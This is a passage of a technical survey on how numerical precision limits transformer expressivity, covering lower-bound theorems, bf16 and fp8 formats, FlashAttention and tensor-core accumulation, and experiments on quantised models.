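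Kozachinskiy states the result only asymptotically, but a standard explicit form of the 1995 bound is 4k(t + 2) for k parameters and t operations. For one head of dimension 128 and a feedforward part with 512 hidden neurons, k is 129 and t is about 133,000, so the layer must fail at any precision once n exceeds about 69 million. The communication bound for the same head is much stricter at realistic precisions. With 16 bits per value, it applies from n = 258, and its threshold would reach 69 million only at about 14 million bits per value.

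The size of the feedforward part matters because infinite precision lets attention pack the whole input into one number, from which a large enough feedforward part could compute any function of the input. The 2022 construction by Merrill and colleagues works in much the same way.

Extra precision affects the two tasks differently because their VC dimensions differ. For each y, the test "is z equal to y?" is true for only one z, so the class of these tests has VC dimension 1 at any string length. The VC argument therefore puts no limit on equality or palindromes, and a transformer with enough bits of precision can solve palindromes. For composition, the VC dimension grows with n. Extra precision also raises the threshold for composition, but only up to a ceiling set by the size of the network. Kozachinskiy proves the same kind of ceiling for deciding whether a list of integers contains two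 that add up to zero.

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, extend the method to one layer with several heads. For a given task, they divide the input positions into two groups, treat one group as the input and the other as parameters, and compute the VC dimension of the resulting class. The split-VC dimension is the largest value from any such division. They prove that the number of heads, the vector length or the size of the feedforward part must be at least some fixed power of this value. They do not state the power, so the theorem gives no definite input length.

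It does cover two more tasks at any precision: Match3, which requires checking all triples of tokens in the input, and composing binary relations, such as working out who is whose grandparent from a list of parents. Two layers are enough to compose functions, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues know of no solution for relations with any constant number of layers. Their lower bound applies only to a single layer, so it does not rule out a solution with more layers.

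*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers with several layers and real-valued weights. The parameters are the weights of the untrained network. With k weights of p bits each, there are at most 2^(kp) different networks, which can shatter at most kp inputs. With real weights there are infinitely many networks, so counting them gives no bound, and the proof has to use the form of the functions they compute. A VC bound limits how many inputs a network can be made to label arbitrarily by changing its weights, which is not enough to show that the network cannot solve a particular task.

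### More than one layer

Chen and colleagues have a lower bound for any constant number of layers that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. It applies to decoders, the masked transformers that generate text. The task is a longer version of function composition, with L functions in a row. The result of each function, together with a part of the query, is the input to the next:

```
i1 = z1(i0),   i2 = z2(w1, i1),   i3 = z3(w2, i2),   ...
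```

The prompt lists these functions in reverse order, with the query at the end. Because of the mask, the tokens that describe the last function cannot attend to anything after them, so their representations cannot depend on which of its values the query will need. Each layer can pass on only about 2Hdp bits per token. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that the later tokens' representations are still the same for many different versions of the remaining functions. After the last layer, some of these versions have different correct answers, but the network gives the same output for all of them.

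The theorem states that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task if

```
Hdp  ≤  n^(1/2^(4L))
```

At n = 131,072, the right-hand side is about 2.1 for one layer and 1.05 for two. A layer with 32 heads of length 128 and 16-bit values has Hdp = 65,536. The inequality would hold only at 2^256 tokens (about 10^77) or more for one such layer, and at 2^4096 or more for two. Reducing the precision to 8 bits lowers these lengths to 2^240 and 2^3840, which are still far longer than any real context window.

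The result is more informative about depth. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the task using log precision and vectors whose length grows only as a power of log n. An encoder needs only on the order of log L layers, because its tokens can also attend to later ones. A single-layer decoder can solve the task if it writes an L-step chain of thought.

For models with several layers, no proof gives a threshold nearly as sharp as the one Chakrabarti and colleagues found for a single layer. They attribute this to a lack of techniques for proving lower bounds.

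## The precision of bf16 and fp8 inference at real context lengths

Most of the proofs so far assume that every value in a network has the same precision p. The software that runs large language models uses at least two formats in each layer, a narrow one for storing numbers and a wider one for adding them. The assumption of constant precision may therefore fit some steps of a forward pass much better than others, and the fit also depends on how many tokens the model reads.

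### Five number formats

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the significand sizes and ranges of the formats that current NVIDIA GPUs support. The significand bits in the table below include the leading 1, so each figure is one higher than the number of mantissa bits.

| Format | Significand bits | All integers exact up to | Largest value | Smallest positive value | 1/n rounds to zero from n = |
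|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 3.4 · 10^38 | 2^−149 | 1.4 · 10^45 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2,048 | 65,504 | 2^−24 | 33,554,432 |
| bf16 | 8 | 256 | 3.4 · 10^38 | 2^−133 | 2.2 · 10^40 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 448 | 2^−9 | 1,024 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 3 | 8 | 57,344 | 2^−16 | 131,072 |

A format with s significand bits can represent every integer up to 2^s exactly, but not 2^s + 1, so a running total of ones stops at 2^s if the computer rounds after every addition. The last column follows from the smallest positive value, since 1/n rounds to zero once it is at most half that value.

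The total number of bits is a poor guide to either limit. Both bf16 and fp16 have 16 bits, but bf16 can count only to 256, while fp16 can count to 2,048. However, bf16 can store 1/n as a nonzero value for any realistic text length n, while fp16 rounds it to zero at about 34 million tokens.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the two fp8 formats, recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for the gradients in training. Before converting a block of numbers to fp8, software normally multiplies them all by one factor that brings the largest close to the top of the range, then undoes the scaling after the next matrix multiplication. This shifts the range without widening it or adding digits. In a scaled E4M3 block, any entry smaller than about 1/458,752 of the largest still becomes zero.

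### One token through a layer

Suppose a model has read 131,072 tokens and is computing the next one. The current token's vector enters a layer in bf16, and the layer multiplies it by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In an fp8 model, both the weights and the vector are in E4M3 for this multiplication, but the products go into a wider accumulator. Micikevicius and colleagues expect the results to be in higher precision, with software converting them to fp8 only if it will store them in fp8.

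Rounding in these sums affects the result, but the effect does not get worse as the text gets longer, because the number of terms depends only on the network's width. The order of addition does not limit what the feedforward part can represent. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that large enough feedforward networks with common activation functions can represent every function between suitable sets of floating-point numbers, whatever fixed order the hardware uses to add.

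The model caches each new token's key and value with those of all earlier tokens. The cache is usually the largest thing that grows with the text, so it is a good candidate for narrow formats. A bf16 cache has 8 significant bits per entry, and an E4M3 cache has 4, plus the shared scale factors. *MpFA* (2026) goes further, with 4-bit queries and keys and 8-bit values.

An attention kernel (a GPU program for the attention operation) then multiplies the query by every cached key and produces the scores in fp32. This is true even of *MpFA*, which stores values in fewer bits but keeps its sums in fp32. On the data-centre version of Blackwell, NVIDIA's GPU generation after Hopper, the *MpFA* kernel's fp32 accumulators for scores and outputs fill its entire allocation of a special on-chip memory.

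The kernel subtracts the highest score from each score and takes exponentials, again in fp32. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports the error of this step on four million random inputs. The hardware's exponential unit has a maximum relative error of about 1.4 · 10^−7. Because that unit is slow, the paper's kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial instead, and with a cubic polynomial the error is about 600 times larger. This makes almost no difference, because the kernel then rounds the exponentials to bf16 before multiplying them by the values, which causes an error of up to 0.39% with either method.

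After the weighted sum, the kernel divides once and writes the result, normally in a 16-bit format. The layer multiplies this result by another weight matrix and adds the product to the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In bf16, adding less than about 0.2% of an entry's current value leaves the entry unchanged.

The residual stream is harder to store in fp8 than the inputs to matrix multiplications. Micikevicius and colleagues tried both on a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, without calibrating a scale factor for each tensor. The model's perplexity (lower is better) was 10.19 in bf16. Several settings matched this when only the inputs to matrix multiplications were in E4M3. When the residual connections were also in E4M3, no single setting was accurate enough, and one gave 12.59.

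### How a kernel adds over the whole text

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, reads the cached keys and values in tiles. In the FlashAttention-4 kernel a tile has 128 tokens. For the current token, the kernel keeps the highest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (l) and a running weighted sum of values (O). It updates them like this:

```
for each tile:
    m_new = max(m, highest score in the tile)
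    l = exp(m − m_new) · l  +  sum of exp(s_j − m_new) over the tile
    O = exp(m − m_new) · O  +  sum of exp(s_j − m_new) · v_j over the tile
    m = m_new

output = O / l
```

The factor exp(m − m_new) corrects the old totals when a higher score appears. FlashAttention-4 postpones this correction until it would exceed a factor of 256, which saves time. The delay does not change the result in exact arithmetic, because both totals have the same scale when the kernel divides them. Processing 131,072 tokens takes 1,024 tiles and only one division.

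Adding in blocks reduces rounding error. If a program adds 131,072 positive numbers one by one in fp32, rounding error can reach 0.8% of the total. If it first adds the 128 numbers in each tile and then adds the 1,024 tile totals, each number goes through at most 1,152 additions, and the error bound falls to about 0.007%, not counting error from rescaling.

This procedure rounds far more often than exact-then-round summation but less often than step-by-step rounding over individual tokens, so it matches neither summation rule from the theorems. Park, Hwang and colleagues also point out that GPUs often add in an order that depends on the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different sums on different machines.

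### Uniform attention over 257 tokens

Bf16 cannot represent 257, so Li and colleagues took Llama 2 as evidence that a model can work well without uniform attention over even 257 tokens. Their formal definition of softmax also rounds the normalised weights.

If the denominator were a running total in bf16, it would stop growing at 256. At Llama 2's full context length of 4,096 tokens, each weight would be 1/256 and the weights would add up to 16, so the head's output would be 16 times too large.

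FlashAttention kernels work differently. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), a version for Hopper GPUs such as the H100, keeps intermediate softmax results in fp32. When all scores are equal, every exponential is exp(0) = 1, so their sum l is the number of tokens, which fp32 represents exactly up to 16,777,216. The kernel therefore computes l = 257 for 257 tokens and l = 1,048,576 for 1,048,576 tokens.

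These kernels also never store the weight 1/257. What they multiply by the values is the exponential, which is 1 for every token, and the division comes at the end. Older implementations, which Shah and colleagues call standard attention, do write the full matrix of normalised weights to memory. Even there, bf16 would cause little trouble:

```
1/257            = 0.00389105...
nearest bf16     = 255/65,536 = 0.00389099...
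257 such weights = 65,535/65,536
```

bf16 can store 1/257 almost exactly, although it cannot store 257. Li and colleagues are right about bf16 accumulators, but their example does not show that Llama 2 worked without uniform attention, because the software it runs on can compute uniform attention.

Storing the output in bf16 does limit how much information about the sum reaches the rest of the network. Suppose a head counts the 1s among 131,072 bits, using each bit as its own value. If 65,537 of the bits are 1s, the accumulator holds exactly 65,537 and the output should be 0.5000076, but bf16 rounds this to 0.5, the same output as for a tie. For outputs between one half and one, about 512 neighbouring counts round to each bf16 number.

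Different values avoid the problem for a majority vote. If each 1 contributes +1 and each 0 contributes −1, the sum is 2 and the output is 2/131,072 = 2^−16, which bf16 stores exactly. The sign is correct however close the vote is. Every partial sum in this example is an integer far below 16,777,216, so fp32 never rounds, and rounding at each step gives the same result as summing exactly and rounding once, in any order. The choice between these two rounding rules, which separates AC0 from TC0 in the proofs, therefore makes no difference to this head at any current context length.

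### What tensor cores keep

The kernels compute the sums in matrix products on tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication units of NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA only partly documents their arithmetic, so Khattak and Mikaitis inferred it by experiment. They ran inputs whose results would differ between possible designs and built a software model from the results. They then compared the model with the hardware on up to ten million random inputs, correcting it until every bit matched.

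A tensor core adds a group of products to the running total in one step. It lines up all the numbers with the largest one, cuts off digits beyond a fixed distance, adds the shortened numbers exactly, and truncates the result to fp32. *Hawkeye* (2026) independently found the same procedure on Hopper for fp16 inputs, with 16 products per step, 25 internal bits and rounding towards zero. The next table gives the measured figures for fp32 output. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming that every product is 1.

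| GPU | Inputs | Products per step | Fractional bits kept | Running total stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | fp16, bf16 | 8 | 24 | 33,554,432 |
| H100, H200, B200 | fp16, bf16 | 16 | 25 | 67,108,864 |
| H100, H200 | fp8 | 32 | 13 | 16,384 |
| B200 | fp8 | 32 | 25 | 67,108,864 |

Three of these limits are higher than fp32's own 16,777,216 because the unit adds 8, 16 or 32 ones before it has to round.

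The exception is fp8 on Hopper. Its accumulator is the size of an fp32 number, and Shah and colleagues describe it as fp32, but once the total reaches 16,384, adding 1 no longer changes it because the unit truncates the 1. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation puts the precision of these sums between half and single precision. In the same paper's test on a B200, E4M3 accumulators were correct in every bit for totals up to 2^24.

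For a head that attends uniformly to 131,072 tokens, all with value 1, the correct output is 1. In FlashAttention-3 with fp8 on an H100, tensor cores sum the numerator and the kernel sums the denominator separately. By the measured rules for tensor-core addition, the numerator stops growing at 16,384 while the denominator reaches 131,072, so the output is 1/8. Real values have mixed signs, which keeps the totals smaller and the loss less severe. Software can prevent the loss by starting a new tensor-core sum every few tiles and adding the results in ordinary fp32, though this is somewhat slower. Precision also depends on the instruction, as Khattak and Mikaitis found that a different one for fp8 products on the H100 converts the inputs to fp16 first and then uses the more precise unit.

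With bf16 inputs, the losses stay small at these lengths. Each step on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU can lose at most about five units in the last place of fp32. When the terms are positive, the losses all have the same sign and add up to at most 0.5% over the 8,192 steps for 131,072 tokens, which is about the size of the final rounding error in bf16. For a million tokens, the worst case is about 4%.

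Shah and colleagues compared whole kernels with a 64-bit reference, using random inputs with occasional large outliers. The root-mean-square error was 1.9 · 10^−4 for their fp16 kernel and 3.2 · 10^−4 for standard fp16 attention, which keeps fewer intermediate results in fp32. With fp8 inputs, the error was 9.1 · 10^−3, nearly 50 times that of their fp16 kernel, even with separate scale factors for each block and a technique to spread out the outliers.

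### Weights that vanish in fp8

Constant-precision theorems often depend on uniform weights of 1/n rounding to zero, which gives the network a finite attention span. In E4M3 this would happen at 1,024 tokens if a kernel stored normalised weights without scaling them. FlashAttention-3 stores exponentials relative to the highest score, so they never round to zero under uniform attention. A weight rounds to zero when its token's score is too far below the highest one, however many tokens there are.

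E4M3 rounds an exponential of 2^−10 or less to zero, which happens when a token's score is about 6.9 or more below the highest. Suppose one token among 131,072 has a score 7 above all the others. Each of the others has an exponential of e^−7, or about 0.0009. Together they should have 119.5 times the weight of the top token, or 99% of the total, but E4M3 rounds them all to zero. The output is then the top token's value divided by 120.5 if the denominator uses the unrounded exponentials, or the top token's value alone if it uses the rounded ones.

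According to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), two other low-precision kernels require the second option, using the same approximation in the numerator and denominator. This guarantees that the weights add up to 1 but does not restore the lost tokens.

Scaling helps more. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which uses 4-bit numbers, scales each tile of exponentials before the second matrix product. In E4M3, a factor of 256 would still fit below the maximum of 448 and would lower the cut-off from 2^−10 to 2^−18, which corresponds to a score 12.5 below the highest. At 131,072 tokens, the tokens rounded to zero could account for at most a third of the total weight before rounding. At 1,048,576 tokens, they could account for up to 80%. The problem therefore returns with longer text, but only when very many tokens have scores just below the cut-off. In bf16, the cut-off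 is so low that no real text is long enough to cause the problem.

### Block sums and the AC0 bound

Tensor cores also break an assumption behind the AC0 theorem for constant precision, that rounded addition preserves order. When the running total passes a power of 2, the tensor core cuts off one more bit from every product in the group it is adding. Because of the combined loss, when the same group is added to two different totals, the total that started larger can end up smaller.

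For bf16 inputs on an H100 or B200, take a group of 16 products that consists of fifteen 0.25s and one −1. Under the measured rules, adding it has these effects:

```
total 16,777,215:   + 3.75 − 1 = 16,777,217.75,  truncated to 16,777,216
total 16,777,216:   + 0    − 1 = 16,777,215
```

In the second line, the total has reached 2^24, so the unit cuts off digits below 0.5 and each 0.25 becomes zero. If the same group arrives repeatedly, the total alternates between two values, as the parity automaton does.

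A single attention head could use this to compute parity. Suppose all scores are equal and each input bit takes up 16 consecutive tokens, which the tensor core adds in one step. The values are the group above for a 1 and all zeros for a 0. An opening group sets the total to 16,777,215, and a closing group subtracts it. The numerator is then 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even, for an input of any length. Since parity is not in AC0, the AC0 bound does not hold for this arithmetic, even though every number has a fixed format.

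A trained model is very unlikely to do this, because slight differences between the scores would ruin it. But the possibility means that the AC0 bound for constant precision does not apply to the GPUs that run these models. A network of fixed width and depth with this arithmetic is still in NC1, a weaker bound, because a running total with a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton, whatever its rounding rule, and NC1 contains everything a finite automaton can compute.

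### Three uses of log n bits

The usual reason for assuming log precision is that a network needs about log2 n bits to handle n tokens. That is 13 bits for 8,192 tokens, 17 for 131,072, and 20 for 1,048,576. Whether formats such as bf16 and fp8 provide enough bits depends on what the network uses them for.

| Purpose | What it requires | bf16 storage | E4M3 storage | fp32 accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
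| Exact counting to n | 13, 17 or 20 significand bits | no (8) | no (4) | yes (24) |
| Averaging over n tokens | a range that includes 1/n, or a late division | yes | only with a late division or scaling | yes |
| Addressing one of n positions | 13, 17 or 20 bits in the whole key | yes | yes | yes |

Counting tokens exactly in a single number requires enough significand bits to hold the count. bf16 and fp8 run out of bits well before 8,192 tokens, while fp32 has four more than it needs for a million. The fp8 units on Hopper keep 14 significant bits in total, which is enough for 8,192 tokens but not for 131,072.

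Averaging over a long context requires exponent range more than precision. Each token in an average over 1,048,576 tokens has a weight of 2^−20, which five or six exponent bits can represent, so bf16's eight provide far more range than necessary. The stored average is accurate to 8 bits at any context length.

Addressing can spread its bits over many entries. A key with 128 entries, the size in the earlier communication bounds for Llama 2, has room for the 20 binary digits of any position up to 1,048,576, written as +1 or −1, which every format in the table stores exactly. If each matching digit adds 4 to the score and each mismatch subtracts 4, a position with k wrong digits scores 8k less than the target. The other 1,048,575 positions together then have

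```
(1 + e^−8)^20 − 1  =  0.0067
```

times the target's weight, so the target gets 99.3%. This works in E4M3 as well as in bf16. Between 8,192 tokens and a million, the number of entries needed grows only from 13 to 20, so the head is wide enough from the start.

A network that kept the position in one entry would do much worse. Between 65,536 and 131,072, bf16 has only every 512th integer, so position 100,000 becomes 99,840. The same error can occur with rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle proportional to the position. If the software rounds the position to bf16 before calculating the angle, it uses the angle for a different token. If it calculates the angle in fp32 and rounds only the rotated entries to bf16, each entry is off by at most 0.4%.

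### Why one model cannot settle the choice

At bounded input lengths, real accumulators satisfy both the constant-precision and log-precision assumptions. A 32-bit accumulator has constant precision and stays within a log-precision limit of 2.5 · log2 n bits, which is 32.5 bits at 8,192 tokens and 50 bits at 1,048,576. Only inputs longer than a model's maximum length could separate the two assumptions, and the model cannot take such inputs. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid choosing between the assumptions by treating the precision p as a plain number and asking what a layer can do with exactly p bits.

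Storage formats have become narrower as context length n has grown. Shah and colleagues trace them from fp16 in 2017 to bf16 in 2020, then fp8 with Hopper and 4-bit formats with Blackwell. Meanwhile, contexts grew from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to a million, which raised log2 n from 11 to 20. However, NVIDIA increased the precision of fp8 sums from 13 fractional bits on Hopper to 25 on Blackwell. Lin and Barcelo argue that engineers can upgrade the hardware when they need more precision, and this history gives that argument some support for accumulators but none for storage.

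### Which assumption fits which step

For texts of up to about a million tokens, the steps of a forward pass match the assumptions as follows.

| Step | Format | Terms in the sum | Best assumption | Closest summation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | bf16 or scaled E4M3 | no sum | constant precision | none needed |
| Cached keys and values | bf16, scaled E4M3 or narrower | no sum | constant precision | none needed |
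| Scores | fp32 | size of the key | constant precision | block sums, little effect |
| Exponentials | fp32, then bf16 or E4M3 | no sum | constant precision | none needed |
| Softmax denominator | fp32 | n | log precision | exact-then-round for counts |
| Weighted sum of values | fp32 | n | log precision | exact-then-round for counts |
| The same sum in fp8 on Hopper | 14 significant bits | n | log precision up to 16,384 tokens, then constant | step-by-step, in groups of 32 |
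| Final division | fp32, then 16 bits | no sum | constant precision | none needed |
| Residual stream | usually 16 bits | set by depth | constant precision | step-by-step |

Only the two long sums need log precision. London and Kanade's result for low-precision weights is close to this arrangement, except that it assumes activations keep about log n bits between layers. A bf16 activation has only 8 significant bits, so a longer value has to be spread over several entries.

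The consequences for one head differ accordingly:

| Task | Constant precision, step-by-step rounding | Log precision | Unbounded precision | bf16 storage and fp32 sums at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator for equal scores | stops growing at some length | exact | exact | exact |
| Sign of a majority vote | wrong at some length | correct | correct | correct |
| Full count in one stored entry | lost at some length | kept | kept | lost, 8 bits remain |
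| Finding one position | needs about log2 n entries | possible with a few entries | possible with a few entries | 17 of 128 entries |
| Upper bound for one pass | AC0 | TC0 | neither applies | no class, since the length has a limit |

The assumption of unbounded precision fits none of the inference steps. Constructions that rely on it store the whole input in a single number, but a 131,072-bit input would fill 4,096 fp32 numbers.

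If contexts keep growing and the formats stay the same, log precision will eventually stop describing the long sums accurately. For arbitrary counts in fp32, it fails above 16,777,216 tokens, 16 times the longest length considered here. In fp8 on Hopper, it already fails unless the kernel splits the sum.

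## Controlled experiments that vary precision or test its predictions

The theorems so far concern expressivity, which is whether suitable weights exist. Experiments with trained networks measure learnability, which is whether training finds those weights. If a trained network gets its test inputs right, suitable weights exist for inputs of that kind, but a failure may mean either that there are none or that training missed them. Few of the experiments below vary only the precision.

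### Comparing strings after quantisation

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their one-bit theorem on a one-layer transformer that reads two strings of m bits and decides whether they are equal. For each length m, they trained ten networks in float32 from different random seeds, and these networks averaged at least 99.6% accuracy. They then rounded all weights and activations to a narrower format and tested the networks again. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over the ten seeds. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. INT8 means 8-bit fixed point.

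| Format | Bits passed on | m = 15 | m = 30 | m = 50 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT12 | 120 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.7 ± 1.0 | 97.4 ± 8.1 | 95.0 ± 16.0 |
| INT8 | 80 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.2 ± 5.7 | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 94.2 ± 12.2 |
| INT6 | 60 | 86.5 ± 20.3 | 85.0 ± 19.0 | 88.5 ± 11.6 | 71.2 ± 20.5 |
| INT4 | 40 | 72.4 ± 16.3 | 64.6 ± 16.1 | 74.2 ± 16.9 | 58.7 ± 16.6 |
| fp16 | 160 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.7 ± 0.9 | 95.0 ± 15.7 | 91.8 ± 17.8 |
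| fp8 (E4M3) | 80 | 85.7 ± 17.0 | 79.3 ± 20.0 | 87.6 ± 14.4 | 70.9 ± 25.1 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 80 | 73.4 ± 17.7 | 75.0 ± 21.1 | 59.3 ± 17.7 | 60.5 ± 18.2 |

The second column gives the communication bound H(d + 1)p, which is 10p bits for two heads of dimension 4. If m is larger than this bound, the layer must be wrong on at least one pair of strings.

The standard deviations are large because rounding breaks some networks and leaves others intact. For INT12 at length 100, nine perfect networks and one no better than guessing would give almost exactly the reported mean and deviation. With ten networks per cell, the gap between INT6 and INT4 at length 100 is about 1.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance, while the gap between INT8 and E5M2 is about five standard errors.

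Accuracy falls as precision decreases, but the bit count explains little of the pattern. At length 100, INT8 is below the bound and still scores 94%. At length 50, E5M2 and INT8 both have 80 bits available, but E5M2 scores 59% and INT8 scores 99.5%. At length 15, INT4 has more than twice the bits it needs and scores only 72%. The number of significant digits is a better guide to accuracy. E4M3 scores within six points of INT6 at every length, and E5M2 always scores closer to INT4 than to INT8. The fp8 formats use four or five of their bits for exponents, and this task seems to gain little from the extra range.

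The test strings were also much easier to compare than the theorem's worst case. Unequal strings differed in 75% of their positions, so a network could do well by checking only a few. If it compares four positions, two unequal strings of length 100 will agree at all four about 0.3% of the time, which would give an overall accuracy of 99.8% with a four-bit message. A layer of this size should be able to do this even in INT4. It could give each of the eight relevant tokens an attention weight of 1/8 and use a separate output entry for each pair, so that matching bits cancel. The 59% that INT4 scored at length 100 therefore reflects how rounding affected the float32 solutions, and is probably far from the best that 4-bit weights can do. Unequal strings that differ in a single bit would be a harder test and closer to the theorem.

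The bound depends on the precision of the partial sums inside attention, but Chakrabarti and colleagues describe rounding weights and activations. If the sums stayed in float32, the layer could pass on 320 bits, and the bound would not apply to any cell in the table.

After this test, they retrained the networks for 500 steps, rounding the weights after each step. Accuracy at length 100 barely changed for INT8 (92.7%) and INT4 (59.7%), and rose by about five points for E4M3 (76.0%) and E5M2 (65.3%). Chakrabarti and colleagues take this as a hint that the networks already had the best weights available in each format. Another possible explanation is that rounding erased the updates. At their learning rate of 0.001, a typical update changes a weight by about 0.001, while a 4-bit format that covers −1 to 1 has gaps of 1/7, so nearly every update is lost if training continues from the rounded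 weights. Keeping a float32 copy of the weights avoids this problem because small updates can add up there.

### Arithmetic with float32, bf16 and int4

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines theorems about arithmetic with experiments. The theorems concern how wide a network with a fixed number of layers must be to output the answer without intermediate steps.

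| Task | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | width of order n² is enough | constant width is enough |
| Add k numbers of n digits | no polynomial width is enough | constant width is enough |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | no polynomial width is enough | width of order n² is enough |

The impossible cases follow from the AC0 bound of Li and colleagues, because both tasks involve counting. A network that can add a long list of numbers can count the 1s in a string by adding its bits, and multiplication can count too:

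```
1011 × 1111 = 1123221
```

The middle digit is 3, the number of 1s in 1011. For longer strings, zeros between the digits keep the counts from overlapping.

For the positive result on long lists, the network groups the digits into blocks that are long enough to limit carries. With three decimal numbers, blocks of two digits are enough:

```
44055 + 18754 + 905

block totals    4 + 1 + 0 = 5     40 + 87 + 9 = 136     55 + 54 + 5 = 114
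keep                        5                    36                    14
pass left                                         1                     1
result                      6                    37                    14     =  63714
```

After this step, a block can send its neighbour a further carry of at most 1. A block that now holds 100 or more sends one, a block that holds 98 or less does not, and a block that holds 99 sends one only if it receives one. To tell whether a block receives a carry, the network has to find the nearest lower block that does not hold 99, which attention can do. The block totals grow with k, so each needs about log k bits, which log precision provides but constant precision does not.

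Feng and colleagues trained three-layer and five-layer transformers from scratch, once in float32 and once in bf16. They used 51.2 million examples per run and reported the best of three seeds. For two 32-digit numbers, float32 accuracy was 99.3% in binary and 99.2% in decimal, compared with 95.9% and 94.1% for bf16. With three binary numbers, float32 accuracy stayed close to perfect, while bf16 accuracy fell steeply between 7 and 10 digits. In binary multiplication, bf16 accuracy dropped sharply at 13 digits.

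Feng and colleagues read these results as support for the theorems, but the addition test does not distinguish between the two precision assumptions. Adding two numbers is in AC0, so adding three is too, since it takes only two such additions. The impossibility theorem applies only when the number of addends grows, and the test always used three. Multiplication is a better test because its difficulty grows with the number of digits.

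The limited precision of bf16 could also explain the drop in addition, but this explanation does not fit multiplication. bf16 represents every integer only up to 256, while three 6-digit binary numbers add up to at most 189 and three 7-digit numbers to at most 381. A network that kept the whole sum in one entry would therefore start to fail at about the observed length. In multiplication, two 5-digit binary numbers can already have a product of 961, yet the sharp drop came at 13 digits.

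A simpler possibility is that training went worse in bf16. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes instabilities in bf16 training, even though bf16 is now the usual 16-bit format for large models. Standard mixed-precision methods keep a float32 copy of the weights. Without one, a bf16 weight between 0.5 and 1 can change only in steps of about 0.004, so an update of 0.001, the learning rate in this study, has no effect on it. To separate the causes, one could train every network in float32, round some afterwards, and fine-tune those with a float32 copy of the weights.

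Feng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a 2024 language model, with bf16 as the higher precision and int4 as the lower. They prompted the model to answer without intermediate steps. Accuracy was lower in int4 on every task, by nearly 20% for sums of three long numbers. Fine-tuning on 60,000 examples did not close the gap between the formats, and in some cases the fine-tuned int4 model was no better than the original bf16 model.

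This comparison tests the theorems even less directly, because both int4 methods in the study, AWQ and QLoRA, compress only the weights and leave the activations in a wider format. Given London and Kanade's result on low-precision weights, a drop in accuracy from int4 weights does not indicate that the model has moved from TC0 to AC0. Differences between models can also be much larger than the effect of int4. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 69% of sums of three 7-digit numbers right and GPT-4o mini got 9%.

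### Languages inside and outside the past-only class

Li and Cotterell kept precision fixed, training transformers in float32 to check whether they learned the languages that their temporal-logic theorem assigns to constant precision. The transformers had five layers, a width of 64 and no position vectors. They were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Each language got 15 runs, five seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted as learned if at least one run reached 100% accuracy.

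| Language | In the predicted class | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Contains an a | yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| Contains an a and, somewhere later, a b | yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| Ends with b | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Contains ab as neighbours | no | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| Repetitions of ab | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3% | 53.6% |
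| Even number of b's | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |

The pattern held for all twelve languages tested. The best evidence is a mirror-image pair, "starts with b" and "ends with b". They are equally simple to describe, but only the first is in the class, and only the first was learned. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, reached 100% on every language in its best run, so the training data were good enough for a network to learn from.

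The results also matched a finer prediction. If a network lets tokens attend to themselves, the first two tokens of a string that starts with bb get identical vectors, so the network cannot tell them apart. On the language of strings that start with bb, the best such network reached 95.8%, while one whose tokens attended only to earlier tokens reached 100%.

The implications of these results for precision are less clear. Li and Cotterell point out that the vanishing attention weights the theorem relies on never occurred in their experiments, which used float32 and at most 500 tokens. A head with values of +1 and −1, like the one for majority, outputs zero when the numbers of a's and b's match. Combined with a check that no a comes after a b, which is in the past-only class, this recognises equal numbers of a's and b's at every tested length. Suitable float32 weights therefore exist for these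 strings, but training did not produce them.

The errors at longer lengths may come from how the non-members were built. Each had one a or one b too few, so the head's output for a string of length L would be 1/L or −1/L. In training, L was at most 39. A network that treats everything between −1/80 and 1/80 as zero gets all the training strings right and accepts every such non-member longer than 80. This is a guess about what the networks learned, but such a network would make errors at longer lengths even with unlimited precision.

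Parity is another case where suitable weights exist but are hard to find. Li and Cotterell cite a 2022 paper in which David Chiang and Peter Cholak construct a transformer that recognises parity using special position vectors, and note that standard training does not find this solution. They also mention an earlier study that reported success on equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and suggest that their longer test strings may explain why their results differ.

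### Languages on which the precision assumptions disagree

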